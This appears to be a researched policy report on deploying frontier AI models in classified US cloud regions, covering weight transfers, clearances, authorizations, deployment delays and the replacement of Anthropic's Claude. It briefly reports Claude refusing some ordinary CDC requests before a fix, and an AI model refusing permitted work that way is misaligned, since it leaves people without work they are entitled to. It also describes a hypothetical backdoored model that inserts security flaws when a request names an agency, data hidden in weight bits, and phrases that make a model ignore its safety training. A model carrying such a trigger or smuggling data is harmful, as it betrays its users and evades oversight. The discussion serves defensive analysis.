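Suppose a model server in a Top Secret region keeps crashing, and the developer's engineers want to see the error log. The log might include part of an analyst's question, the name of a classified program or the address of a sensitive system. Someone on the high side has to remove these details, and someone with release authority has to approve the result. The cross-domain solution then checks the file's format and classification label, searches it for forbidden words and sends it over a separate one-way path.

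Software can check some transfers without a human reviewer. Military messages in a fixed format have a field for their classification, and a filter can reject any message whose label is too high for the destination. Free text is harder to check because a harmless-looking sentence can reveal a secret to a reader who knows the context. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore wants the person who approves a release to understand the information in it.

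The centre also warns that people are bad at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the material becomes longer or arrives more often. Asking the same reviewers to approve more files each day would therefore speed up release but lead to more mistakes. These limits on review mean that the developer learns slowly, or not at all, why a model failed on classified work.

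Even good review cannot stop a determined insider from hiding data. An insider can encode one message inside another in effectively unlimited ways, for instance in the spacing of a document or the colours of an image. According to the Australian guide, a cross-domain solution that handles complex files can reduce such leaks but is unlikely to eliminate them. Searching for forbidden words catches accidental leaks but does little against someone who avoids those words.

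### Why weights are hard to inspect

Model weights already enter air-gapped systems. Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services that the product's IL6 authorization covers. The product does not need a connection to Google's public cloud, so the weights must arrive with the equipment or through a controlled transfer.

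A filter can verify the developer's signature on a weights file, confirm that the file has the expected size and layout, and check that every entry is a valid number. Some model storage formats allow code to run when someone opens the file, and the filter can reject those. Passing these checks shows that the file is a well-formed set of weights from the expected developer.

Malware scans and human review of a weight file don't reveal how the model will behave. Suppose someone has trained a model to write sound software except when a request mentions a certain agency, in which case it adds a subtle security flaw. This behaviour comes from the combined effect of a huge number of weights, each of which looks ordinary. Nothing in the file corresponds to a line of malicious code, so a malware scanner has nothing to match, and a human reviewer wouldn't know what to look for among a trillion numbers.

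Conversion, the strongest defence for documents, does not help much either. Rounding every weight to fewer digits would destroy a message hidden in the last digits. But conversion has to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and rounding gentle enough to do that will probably preserve a trained-in flaw too. Rounding also changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer matches and someone on the high side has to vouch for the new version.

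Encryption causes a similar conflict. A developer might want to encrypt the weights so that the cloud provider's staff cannot read them during the transfer, but the Australian guide requires a cross-domain solution to decrypt data and inspect it. The operator must either accept an encrypted file without inspecting its contents or allow the inspection system to decrypt the weights.

In practice, an agency has to rely mainly on the developer's reputation, the signature, and tests of the running model. Tests are useful, but they only show how the model responds to the inputs that testers try, so thousands of tests could easily miss a flaw triggered by one unusual phrase.

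Moving weights out of the region is also risky. If an agency trains a model further on classified documents, the new weights may retain some of the documents' contents, and a reviewer cannot check for this by reading the file. An insider could also hide stolen documents in the weights. If the last binary digit of each weight can change without noticeably harming the model, a trillion weights can hold 125 gigabytes of hidden data. An agency would have good reason to keep a model trained on classified documents on the high side permanently.

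### How long the transfers take

A model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, occupies 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The times below are file size divided by link speed. They leave out scanning, approval and interruptions, so real transfers would take longer.

| Data | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 1 Gbit/s | About 2.2 hours |
| 1 TB of weights | 1 Mbit/s | About 93 days |
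| 120 TB of training text | 1 Gbit/s | About 11 days |
| 1 TB of weights | 6 MB of reviewed text a day | Over 450 years |

Link speed is therefore not a major obstacle to bringing in a new model. At 1 gigabit per second, the file could cross in an afternoon, and most of the delay would come from testing and approval. Even a large collection of training text would take less than two weeks to transfer.

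The last row shows how much human review can slow a theft. Six megabytes is about a million words of plain English. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would read 120,000 words, so reviewing six megabytes a day would take about eight people working full time. Even if a useful copy of the model were only a tenth of the original size, as RAND advises defenders to assume, a thief would need about 46 years to get it out at this rate. The thief would also have to disguise the weights as readable text, which would make the process far slower.

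This protection comes from the volume limit and the review. An outbound diode running at 1 gigabit per second would carry the weights out in the same 2.2 hours they took to come in. The Australian guide recommends monitoring the size and quantity of traffic, and raising an alert or blocking the traffic when it exceeds a set threshold. Such a limit would easily catch a terabyte file unless someone had approved an exception for large files.

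### Where the process fails

A person with a portable drive can bypass the diode, the filters and the volume limit. The Australian guide points out that passing a drive between two systems connects them, if only briefly, and that attackers and insiders have crossed air gaps this way. Adam cites fewer leaks and infections from removable media as a reason to install a cross-domain solution. Hand-carried media are still part of normal practice, however. Google's appliance takes its updates from a USB drive, and Bachicha's 2022 talk lists both hand-carrying and data diodes as ways to transfer data. An agency that cannot ban drives has to control who may use them and scan what they contain.

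Cross-domain solutions also depend on people setting them up and maintaining them correctly. An administrator can allow a file type that the filters don't properly inspect, or leave a known flaw unpatched. The Australian guide recommends that different people manage the firewalls, the core components and the audit records, so that no single person can change the whole path. AWS says it can be cumbersome to change a filter's rules without affecting the system's authorization to operate. That discourages careless changes, but it could also delay the correction of a bad rule.

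Adam reports a strong push in the US government to replace local installations of these systems with shared services, some run by cloud providers, because shared services cost less to secure and maintain over time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts shared services but warns that they are more complex, give attackers more to target and make it harder to keep data flows separate. A few well-run services are probably safer than dozens of neglected devices, though one mistake in a shared service could affect many agencies.

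Malicious updates with valid signatures are the hardest failure to catch. A signature proves that the holder of the private key approved a file. If an attacker gets into the provider's development systems and changes the program before the provider signs it, the signature is genuine and every later signature check succeeds. Malware scanning may miss new malicious code, and format conversion would break the program. Testing the update on a few machines reveals crashes, but a hidden function can stay inactive during the test.

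The air gap still limits what a compromised update can do. Malicious code in a classified region cannot contact its author over the internet, so stealing data requires another path back to the low side, such as an outbound transfer or an insider with a drive. Even without such a path, the code could corrupt data, disable services or tamper with a model's weights.

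## Who may run, approve and use a classified region

The people who carry drives across the air gap, review outgoing logs and install updates in a classified region generally have to be American citizens with security clearances, which now take more than six months to get. A government official must approve the region and most of what the provider later adds to it, including AI models. These rules largely determine which developers can work in the region and how many of their engineers can work on a model there.

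### Clearing companies and people

Before its staff can use their clearances, a company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the firm may handle classified information. A firm can't get one just by asking. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the Defense Department's latest cloud rules, lists what a provider needs for IL6: a government sponsor, a classified contract, cleared staff and a review of its managers and ownership. Some executives need clearances too, depending on how the company works. The federal industrial security rule in the eCFR, the online code of regulations, calls the ownership problem "foreign ownership, control, or influence". An AI developer with large foreign investors should expect questions about it.

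The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees cleared companies and carries out most background investigations. An applicant fills in a long questionnaire about jobs, money, travel, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers and may interview neighbours, friends and former employers. An adjudicator then decides whether the person is an acceptable risk.

Some agencies require additional vetting. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former CIA official says that his vetting took about six months and that CIA applicants also take a polygraph, which records signs such as pulse and breathing while the person answers questions. Requirements vary by agency and job, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance may still have to pass a polygraph before working on a particular intelligence system.

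A clearance only makes someone eligible to see classified information. To see any of it, they also need a reason connected to their job, which officials call "need to know", and admission to any compartment involved. An engineer who repairs storage servers in a Top Secret region has no right to read the files on them, even if the repair work makes it possible.

Investigators used to review each cleared person every five years or so, but automated checks now run continuously and raise alerts about possible problems. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Companies complain that they can't tell how long an alert will take to resolve, and that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new classified project.

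### How long a clearance takes

Industry applicants wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a first Secret one, according to DCSA's latest figures. For Top Secret, starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. The decision is also the slowest stage for Secret, at 117 days, so faster investigations alone would not fix the delay.

Officials also quote much lower numbers, mostly because they count different things. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives 60 and 40 days in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), but those figures cover only the investigation and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. DCSA's earlier industry figures, which ClearanceJobs (2026) published in March, also left out the slowest tenth. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a job-board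 article, shows the government-wide Secret figure for one quarter changing from 104 days to 92 between two official reports, neither of which mentions the revision.

| What the figure covers | Period (fiscal 2026) | Secret | Top Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, start to finish, all cases | Latest figures | 197 days | 243 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Industry, start to finish, fastest 90% | First quarter | 156 days | 227 days | ClearanceJobs |
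| Whole government, start to finish | First quarter | 92 days (first given as 104) | 205 days | Jones |
| Investigation only, fastest 90% | Third quarter | 40 days | 60 days | Performance Accountability Council |

The first row is the most useful for an AI developer's planning, though even it may be inaccurate. *What DCSA Actually Does*, another job-board article, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 86 percent of agencies' vetting-time data inaccurate, with a third of it off by more than 20 percent.

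Hiring someone who already has a clearance is far quicker than clearing someone new. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes up to two days to accept someone another part of the Defense Department has already vetted. A GAO director told Congress that over four million people hold clearances, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*, but presumably very few of them can debug a model spread across hundreds of accelerators, and those who can have plenty of other job offers.

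### The citizenship rule

The Defense Department's cloud rules of June 2026 treat any provider employee with access to the systems as an administrator, according to InfusionPoints. This includes engineers, support staff and outside vendors if they can log in, run commands or watch the system remotely. At Impact Levels (IL) 4, 5 and 6, they need a "Tier 3" investigation, the kind used for a Secret clearance. IL6 also requires US citizenship, eligibility for classified access and need to know. *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, by the cloud assessment firm Coalfire, described the same citizenship rule under an earlier edition. Oracle also staffs its Top Secret regions with cleared US citizens, according to CIO Influence's *Oracle Achieves Top Secret Cloud Authorization*.

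The citizenship requirement excludes permanent residents and people on work visas, however skilled or trusted they are. The loss for AI is hard to measure because the leading developers don't publish how many of their engineers are citizens willing to apply for a clearance. The usual figure, the share of researchers born abroad, would overstate the loss because naturalized citizens can hold clearances. It would also leave out American-born engineers who fail the vetting or don't want to go through it.

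The best public evidence of how much the rule costs comes from Microsoft, which tried to get around it. About a decade ago, Defense Department officials suggested that the company hire US citizens to maintain its government cloud. Indy Crowley, who handled the negotiations for Microsoft, told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, that the extra labour would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive. Crowley was arguing for a cheaper alternative at the time, so his estimate is not neutral. Still, Microsoft was already one of the world's largest software employers and didn't think it could staff the work with Americans at an acceptable price.

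### Microsoft's escorted engineers

Microsoft instead had cleared Americans, called "digital escorts", supervise engineers in China who helped maintain Defense Department clouds. The arrangement had lasted nearly a decade when ProPublica revealed it in July 2025.

When an engineer in China took on a support request, an escort in the United States joined the engineer on a video call and pasted the engineer's commands into the government system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. The contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and asked for a Secret clearance, but listed technical skills only as "highly preferred".

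Most escorts couldn't tell a repair from an attack. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, told ProPublica that escorts "would have no idea" if someone ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something malicious. He said such a script could disrupt only a limited set of systems. Microsoft cited escort training and an internal review of requests as safeguards, and a former manager cited audit logs. ProPublica did not establish that any of the foreign engineers had carried out an attack.

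The work concerned Impact Levels 4 and 5, which hold sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. It did not involve the Secret or Top Secret clouds, so it is not evidence that foreign engineers have worked inside a classified region. The episode is more troubling as evidence about oversight, because officials had approved a cloud without understanding who maintained it. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, but the security plan it gave the department in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China, and the department's former chief information officer said he hadn't known.

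Microsoft said within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had left anything in the code, ProPublica reported. In September the Defense Department limited the work to people from "non-adversarial countries" and required technically qualified escorts and detailed logs of every command, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

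In December, Congress followed with a law barring direct or indirect access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The department did not reply when ProPublica asked that month how the investigation and audit were going.

Accounts of the law differ on whom it bars. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a ban on citizens of certain countries, whereas Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located there. A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would be barred only under GovWin IQ's reading. The difference has no effect at IL6, where the job requires US citizenship anyway.

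As InfusionPoints reads them, the June 2026 rules prohibit the approach Microsoft used. A provider may escort a cleaner or delivery driver through the building, but an escort no longer makes up for missing eligibility when someone has electronic access.

These rules don't control who writes the software. Crowley made this point to officials years ago, when he asked one whether only US citizens had worked on products from companies such as IBM, and the official couldn't say. Engineers all over the world write and repair the code that classified regions share with commercial ones. The citizenship rule covers only who may type commands on the high side, so the safety of the code depends on the provider's own reviews and the checks at the gap.

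Erickson said that when an underlying cloud service breaks, only the Microsoft staff who work on that service know how to fix it. If they can't enter the classified region, a cleared colleague has to describe the problem to them in unclassified terms, or they have to reproduce it on an unclassified system. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if the only person who understood its serving software couldn't enter the region because they held a work visa.

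### How a cloud gets approved

Approval begins with the customer deciding how much harm a leak, a corrupted file or an outage would do. That decision determines which security controls the system needs, such as keeping logs of who opened a file. The Defense Department takes its controls from a federal catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, and uses a separate instruction to select them for national security systems.

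DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which DISA has since revised, bases IL6 on high requirements for confidentiality and integrity, and leaves availability largely to the contract. An agency that needs its AI model to stay online therefore has to negotiate availability in its contract.

Assessors then test whether the provider has put the controls in place and whether they work. DISA grades weaknesses in three categories. The most severe category covers weaknesses that would directly and immediately expose data, corrupt it or make it unavailable. A provider can sometimes get approval before fixing everything if it records each remaining gap in a "plan of action and milestones", which names the person responsible and the date for fixing it.

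An authorizing official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This is a management decision by a named person, and another official could look at the same evidence and refuse. For clouds up to Secret, the Defense Department makes the decision twice:

- DISA's official grants a provisional authorization, which means that the cloud service is secure enough in principle to hold the department's data at that level.
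- The customer's own official grants an authorization to operate, which accepts the risk of putting particular information and software on it.

After authorization, the provider must keep looking for weaknesses, report them and submit significant changes for review. DISA can revoke a provisional authorization, but it calls this an extreme measure and prefers to work with the provider on the problem. An agency that has moved its work into a region can't easily leave, so revocation is a weak threat against a large provider.

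DISA grants the provisional authorization for a specific offering, not for the company behind it. A developer that sells its own AI service hosted on a provider's IL6 cloud can rely on the provider's approved buildings, servers and networks, but it still needs a separate DISA authorization for the service itself. If the provider sells the model as part of its own approved catalogue, the provider handles most of the paperwork. Small developers therefore have a strong reason to reach classified customers through a cloud provider.

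DISA's guide covers information only up to Secret. An IL6 authorization does not automatically carry over to the intelligence agencies' process under ICD 503. AWS's Secret cloud has both approvals because it serves defense and intelligence customers.

### Each addition needs its own approval

Approval of a region does not cover everything the provider later installs there. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced that 26 more products in its Top Secret cloud had received ICD 503 authorization, more than three years after the cloud opened. They included Azure Machine Learning, which customers can use to train and run their own models, and the service that supplies OpenAI's models. Oracle started with more than 50 services on its Top Secret networks and planned to add others through "a continuous accreditation process".

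With AI it isn't always clear what the approval covers. Google's IL6 list gives no version numbers for Gemini Pro or Gemini Flash, so a reader can't tell whether a new version of Gemini Pro needs a fresh review or counts as an update to something already approved. The new version could behave quite differently from the old one, and whether it needs a fresh review affects how fast a region can keep up with the commercial market.

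A model can also be on sale in a region before a given authorization covers it, and an agency's own official still has to approve its use. In a newsletter about the unclassified GovCloud, AWS (2026) announced authorization for one group of models at Impact Levels 4 and 5, and listed the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate item. When a company says its model is "available to government", it may mean that the model is on sale, that it is authorized, or that an agency has approved its use.

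Congress evidently thinks the officials take too long. The defense law for 2026 requires "mandatory timelines" for their work on cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Deadlines would help developers whose models go out of date within months, but they could also push officials to approve models before anyone has had time to test them properly.

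### Who may use one

The usual customers are government bodies and their contractors. AWS lists intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, civilian agencies and the defense industry as users of its Secret cloud. Until recently, however, a contractor that wanted its own classified system generally had to build it on its premises.

Since June 2026, Amazon's AWS Secret Cloud for Industry has let contractors run their own classified workloads. An aircraft maker, for example, could use it for its own classified design work and pay for servers as it needed them. The service is open to defense contractors, federally funded research centres and university-affiliated research centres under DCSA's oversight, and runs only in the Secret-East region. Northrop Grumman was the first user. The service has an IL6 provisional authorization from DISA, but each customer also needs DCSA's approval and a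 private connection from a secure building.

Amazon advertises that a new environment can be set up in days, compared with months for buying and installing hardware. That is only possible for a company that already has its facility clearance, cleared staff and secure building. A start-up without them would spend most of the setup time waiting on the government. According to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, Amazon's head of public-sector business said creating the service took years of work with DISA and DCSA.

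Amazon says each customer gets a "physically and logically isolated environment" and can run AI on classified data or train models with it. Amazon doesn't explain what "physically" covers, but if it means separate servers, this is stronger separation than IL6 requires between federal customers.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, announced its own cloud with AWS on 30 June 2026. The cloud holds Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a category of nuclear weapons information set by the Atomic Energy Act, not by the executive order on ordinary classified information. The cloud will connect NNSA's laboratories and factories and host its first work for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science.

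NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud environment with "enterprise authorization" for this data, meaning approval for the whole organisation. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026) reports the same claim from a spokesperson. The type of data and the breadth of the approval are new, but the nuclear complex already had a classified cloud. Sandia Lab News (2025) had reported on a Microsoft Azure Secret cloud that staff across NNSA used to work together.

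### Could a developer keep its own weights there?

No public source establishes whether a frontier developer could lawfully store the weights of its commercial models in a classified region to protect them.

Amazon's terms come closest to answering whether a developer may keep its commercial weights in a classified region, but they don't obviously cover this use. Secret Cloud for Industry is for "contractor-owned classified workloads", and a developer's commercial weights are privately owned and unclassified. The developer can't classify them itself. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers would not ordinarily qualify.

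Unclassified material routinely enters classified regions, including the operating systems, maps and commercial models that agencies use there. A developer with a facility clearance and a classified contract could presumably bring in its weights for that contract. But the government's need would justify that copy, and it's much less clear that the developer could keep the weights there after the contract ended, or store models that no agency had asked for.

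A developer that wanted to isolate a model in a classified region would need written permission from DCSA, the cloud provider and the agency sponsoring its clearance. Even then, its non-citizen engineers could not log in to the system holding the model, its most valuable asset.

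## Serving frontier models in classified regions, and how fast they are updated

Agencies have had commercial frontier models in classified regions since May 2024, when Microsoft deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud. GPT-4 arrived more than a year after its public release, but GPT-5.2 took five weeks in the winter of 2025–26. Removing a model can take much longer. The Defense Department spent about seven months replacing Anthropic's Claude in 2026. The lawsuits over the decision to replace it show that a developer can see and control little once its model is on a classified network.

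### The first models

Microsoft worked for 18 months to get GPT-4 into its Top Secret cloud, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the company's technology chief for strategic missions, said his team wasn't sure how to do it when they started in 2022, according to Manson's *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (2024). He said GPT-4 was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet, and that about 10,000 people could theoretically use it there.

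The intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the model before it could be used for real work. Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* likewise noted that defense officials had to sign off first. Microsoft announced the approval in January 2025, more than eight months after switching the model on, so authorization can come most of a year after deployment.

The model could read an analyst's files but not learn from them. A model's weights also stay fixed during ordinary serving in a public cloud, although Defense One attributed this limit to the air gap. Chappell explained that a model that learned from people's questions might reveal them. Microsoft now lets customers in the air-gapped cloud fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own data.

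AWS made Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet available in its Top Secret cloud in January 2025 through Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. Bedrock already had authority to operate there at launch.

Models also run on classified machines outside the four providers' clouds. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, were to share it. Venado is now a classified machine. This is close to RAND's "on-premises" setting, since the laboratory owns the computer that holds OpenAI's weights.

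### How long each model took

The table counts days from a model's commercial release, first to when it was running on the classified side and then to its authorization.

| Model and region | Commercial release | Running or available | Days | Authorized | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Azure Top Secret | 14 March 2023 | 2 May 2024 | 415 | By 16 January 2025 | At most 674 |
| GPT-4o, Azure Top Secret | 13 May 2024 | Not public | Unknown | By 16 January 2025 | At most 248 |
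| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), AWS Top Secret | 22 October 2024 | January 2025 | 71 to 101 | By launch | At most 101 |
| GPT-5.2, Azure Secret and Top Secret | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 35 | Not announced separately | Unknown |

The authorizations cover the services that run the models (Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock), not each model by name. AWS launched with the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released four months after the original, so measuring Claude's delay from the original release would roughly double it.

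GPT-4 took so long partly because Microsoft had to build the whole system around it. GPT-5.2 went into a service that was already running and approved, and Microsoft also gave it priority. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) credits customers with influencing "an accelerated release timeline". It calls the model "available", which does not necessarily mean that any agency had approved its use.

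These dates come almost entirely from company announcements, which can come out well after the events. In *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025), Microsoft reported in mid-April that DISA had authorized the service for Secret data in early February. Microsoft, like Google, got Top Secret authorization before Secret.

A bigger problem is that companies announce only the models that arrive, so one five-week delivery doesn't mean that a region is always five weeks behind. Rob Sanfilippo, an independent analyst of Microsoft's products, keeps a public roadmap of its government clouds, *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024). In its August 2026 update, GPT-5.2 was the only OpenAI model named for the Secret and Top Secret clouds. If nothing newer had arrived, the best OpenAI model there was about eight months old. Sanfilippo also warns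 that whether and when new services reach these clouds "isn't entirely predictable or assured".

Other developers' delays are harder to measure. Google doesn't specify which versions of Gemini its IL6 list covers, so there is no release date to count from. Service members were using xAI's Grok in the Maven Smart System, a military data platform, by September 2026, but the department has not published when Grok became available there.

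GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's general AI platform, handles unclassified work, though announcements about it are easy to mistake for news of classified deployments. It has offered Gemini since December 2025 and later added Grok and ChatGPT.

### What agents lose without the internet

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. In a classified region, it can't search the web, look up current software documentation or call an outside service. A coding agent that needs a library that isn't installed has to stop unless the region keeps its own copy.

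An old model is more of a handicap in a classified region than on the internet. A model with internet access can look up last week's news, but a model in a classified region can use only its training data and what users or internal systems give it.

The usual remedy is to search the agency's own documents and add the relevant passages to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. AWS sells ready-made tools for this and for building agents, but neither was in its Top Secret cloud when Claude became available there, though AWS planned to add them. A year later, Microsoft still listed better support for agents among its plans for the classified clouds. Customers who wanted these features sooner had to build them themselves.

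A model can still do a lot with internal data. Analysts use Maven, run by the software company Palantir, to organize satellite images and drone footage. They fed the data to Claude and other models to help identify possible military targets, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. None of this work needs the open web, but someone has to connect the model to the right databases.

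Besides the air gap, the Defense Department's own rules and old systems seem to hold agents back. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's complaints about GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. The official couldn't build agents, connect other programs to the models or use them in email, and said that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. That estimate is only one person's impression. Edwards had reported in May that the platform already supported hundreds of thousands of agents, so access probably varies between users.

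### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements to put AI on its Secret and more highly classified networks for "lawful operational use". Military Times listed seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS. Oracle became the eighth.

Four of the companies are the cloud providers. Google, one of the four, also supplies frontier models, as do OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok. Nvidia makes most of the accelerators, and Reflection is a start-up that develops open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Edwards, the companies will provide the resources to field their products on both IL6 and IL7 networks. The department did not immediately answer Noury's question about the financial terms.

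The eight agreements give the department several suppliers to choose from, but each service still needs its own approvals before it can be used. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He argued that the leading model changes every month, so an agency with a single supplier can get stuck with a model that has fallen behind.

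### Replacing Claude

Anthropic was the single supplier. The Defense Department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth said he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk", a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The US and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

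Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The Defense Department gave its offices 180 days to stop using it, until about the start of September.

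In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Michael estimated that 90 percent of the classified work had moved. He said Maven had switched months earlier and the rest would move by the end of the month. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was 220 days after Trump's order and more than a month past the deadline.

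Michael may have oversimplified. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as part of Maven. Most of these sources were anonymous, and Michael had an interest in showing that the switch was going well. His 90 percent figure is also hard to check because he didn't say whether it referred to systems, users or contracts.

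The department may not have stopped using Claude entirely. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether it was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That answer leaves room for other uses, and in May he had described Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, as a separate matter that the government was handling as a whole.

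Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows these models are "not just plug and play". GPT-5.2 arrived in 35 days, which suggests that installing a new model need not take long. Replacing a model also means rewriting instructions tuned to the old one, checking that the new model's answers still work with the surrounding software, and retraining users.

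Michael says the result was worth it, and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He cited no tests. A former senior official told the BBC there had been concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

Seven months is probably longer than an emergency would require. The department was fighting a war with Claude's help, and it kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban. If testers found a dangerous flaw in a classified model, an agency could switch it off the same day, as the civilian agencies did. But it would then have to work without the model until a replacement was ready, so it might be tempted to keep using the flawed one.

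### What the developer can no longer see or change

Anthropic protects its commercial models by training them to behave well, running safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful use, and making customers accept a usage policy. On the Defense Department's systems, only the training works in the usual way. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. The usage policy is only a contract, because Anthropic can't enforce it technically or directly see what users do.

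The California court treated these facts as undisputed. It also accepted that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model or read the department's prompts. Anthropic says in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its other lawsuit, that it can influence how a model operates for the department only before deployment.

The air gap is only part of the reason a developer can't see the prompts sent to its model in a classified region. AWS promises that Bedrock doesn't share customers' queries with model providers, and Microsoft makes a similar promise about OpenAI in its Top Secret cloud. Even without an air gap, a developer that sells through a cloud provider may have agreed not to see the prompts. The air gap also prevents the two companies from changing that arrangement quickly if the developer suspects abuse.

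If a developer discovers a phrase that makes its model ignore its safety training, it can start filtering the phrase on its own servers within hours and search its logs for anyone who has used it. For a classified copy, it has to warn the agency and rely on its staff to do the same. To change the model itself, the developer has to supply a new one, which must be transferred across the air gap and pass the government's tests.

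A 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows why it helps developers to hear about problems early. The agency was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Once Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. In a classified region, the developer might never see the refused prompts.

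A developer also loses the ability to shut down its model once a copy is on a classified network, because only the people running the system there can do so. In June 2026, US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both, according to DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (2026). Anthropic could not have suspended a copy on a classified network.

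The agency and its contractors take over these powers and can keep logs, add filters and stop the model themselves. AWS included Guardrails, its filtering tool, in its Top Secret launch. There is no public information on how well agencies use such tools. Microsoft's announcement of GPT-5.2 still listed better monitoring and safety guardrails for classified deployments as future work.

OpenAI may have kept more control than Anthropic. Its deal with the department reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticizing a rival hours after Anthropic lost the department's business, so his view is weak evidence. The layer would give OpenAI real control on a classified network only if OpenAI had cleared staff inside the region or the agency was willing to act on its advice.

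### The government's case

The Defense Department wants the developer to have as little control as possible. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which he said belonged to the president and the American people. On this view, a supplier may decline to sell a model but may not decide how soldiers use it. The department worries that a reasonable-looking contract restriction could stop it from taking lawful, urgent action in a war.

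Michael gave an example in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of their limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that the company did not object to that use. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

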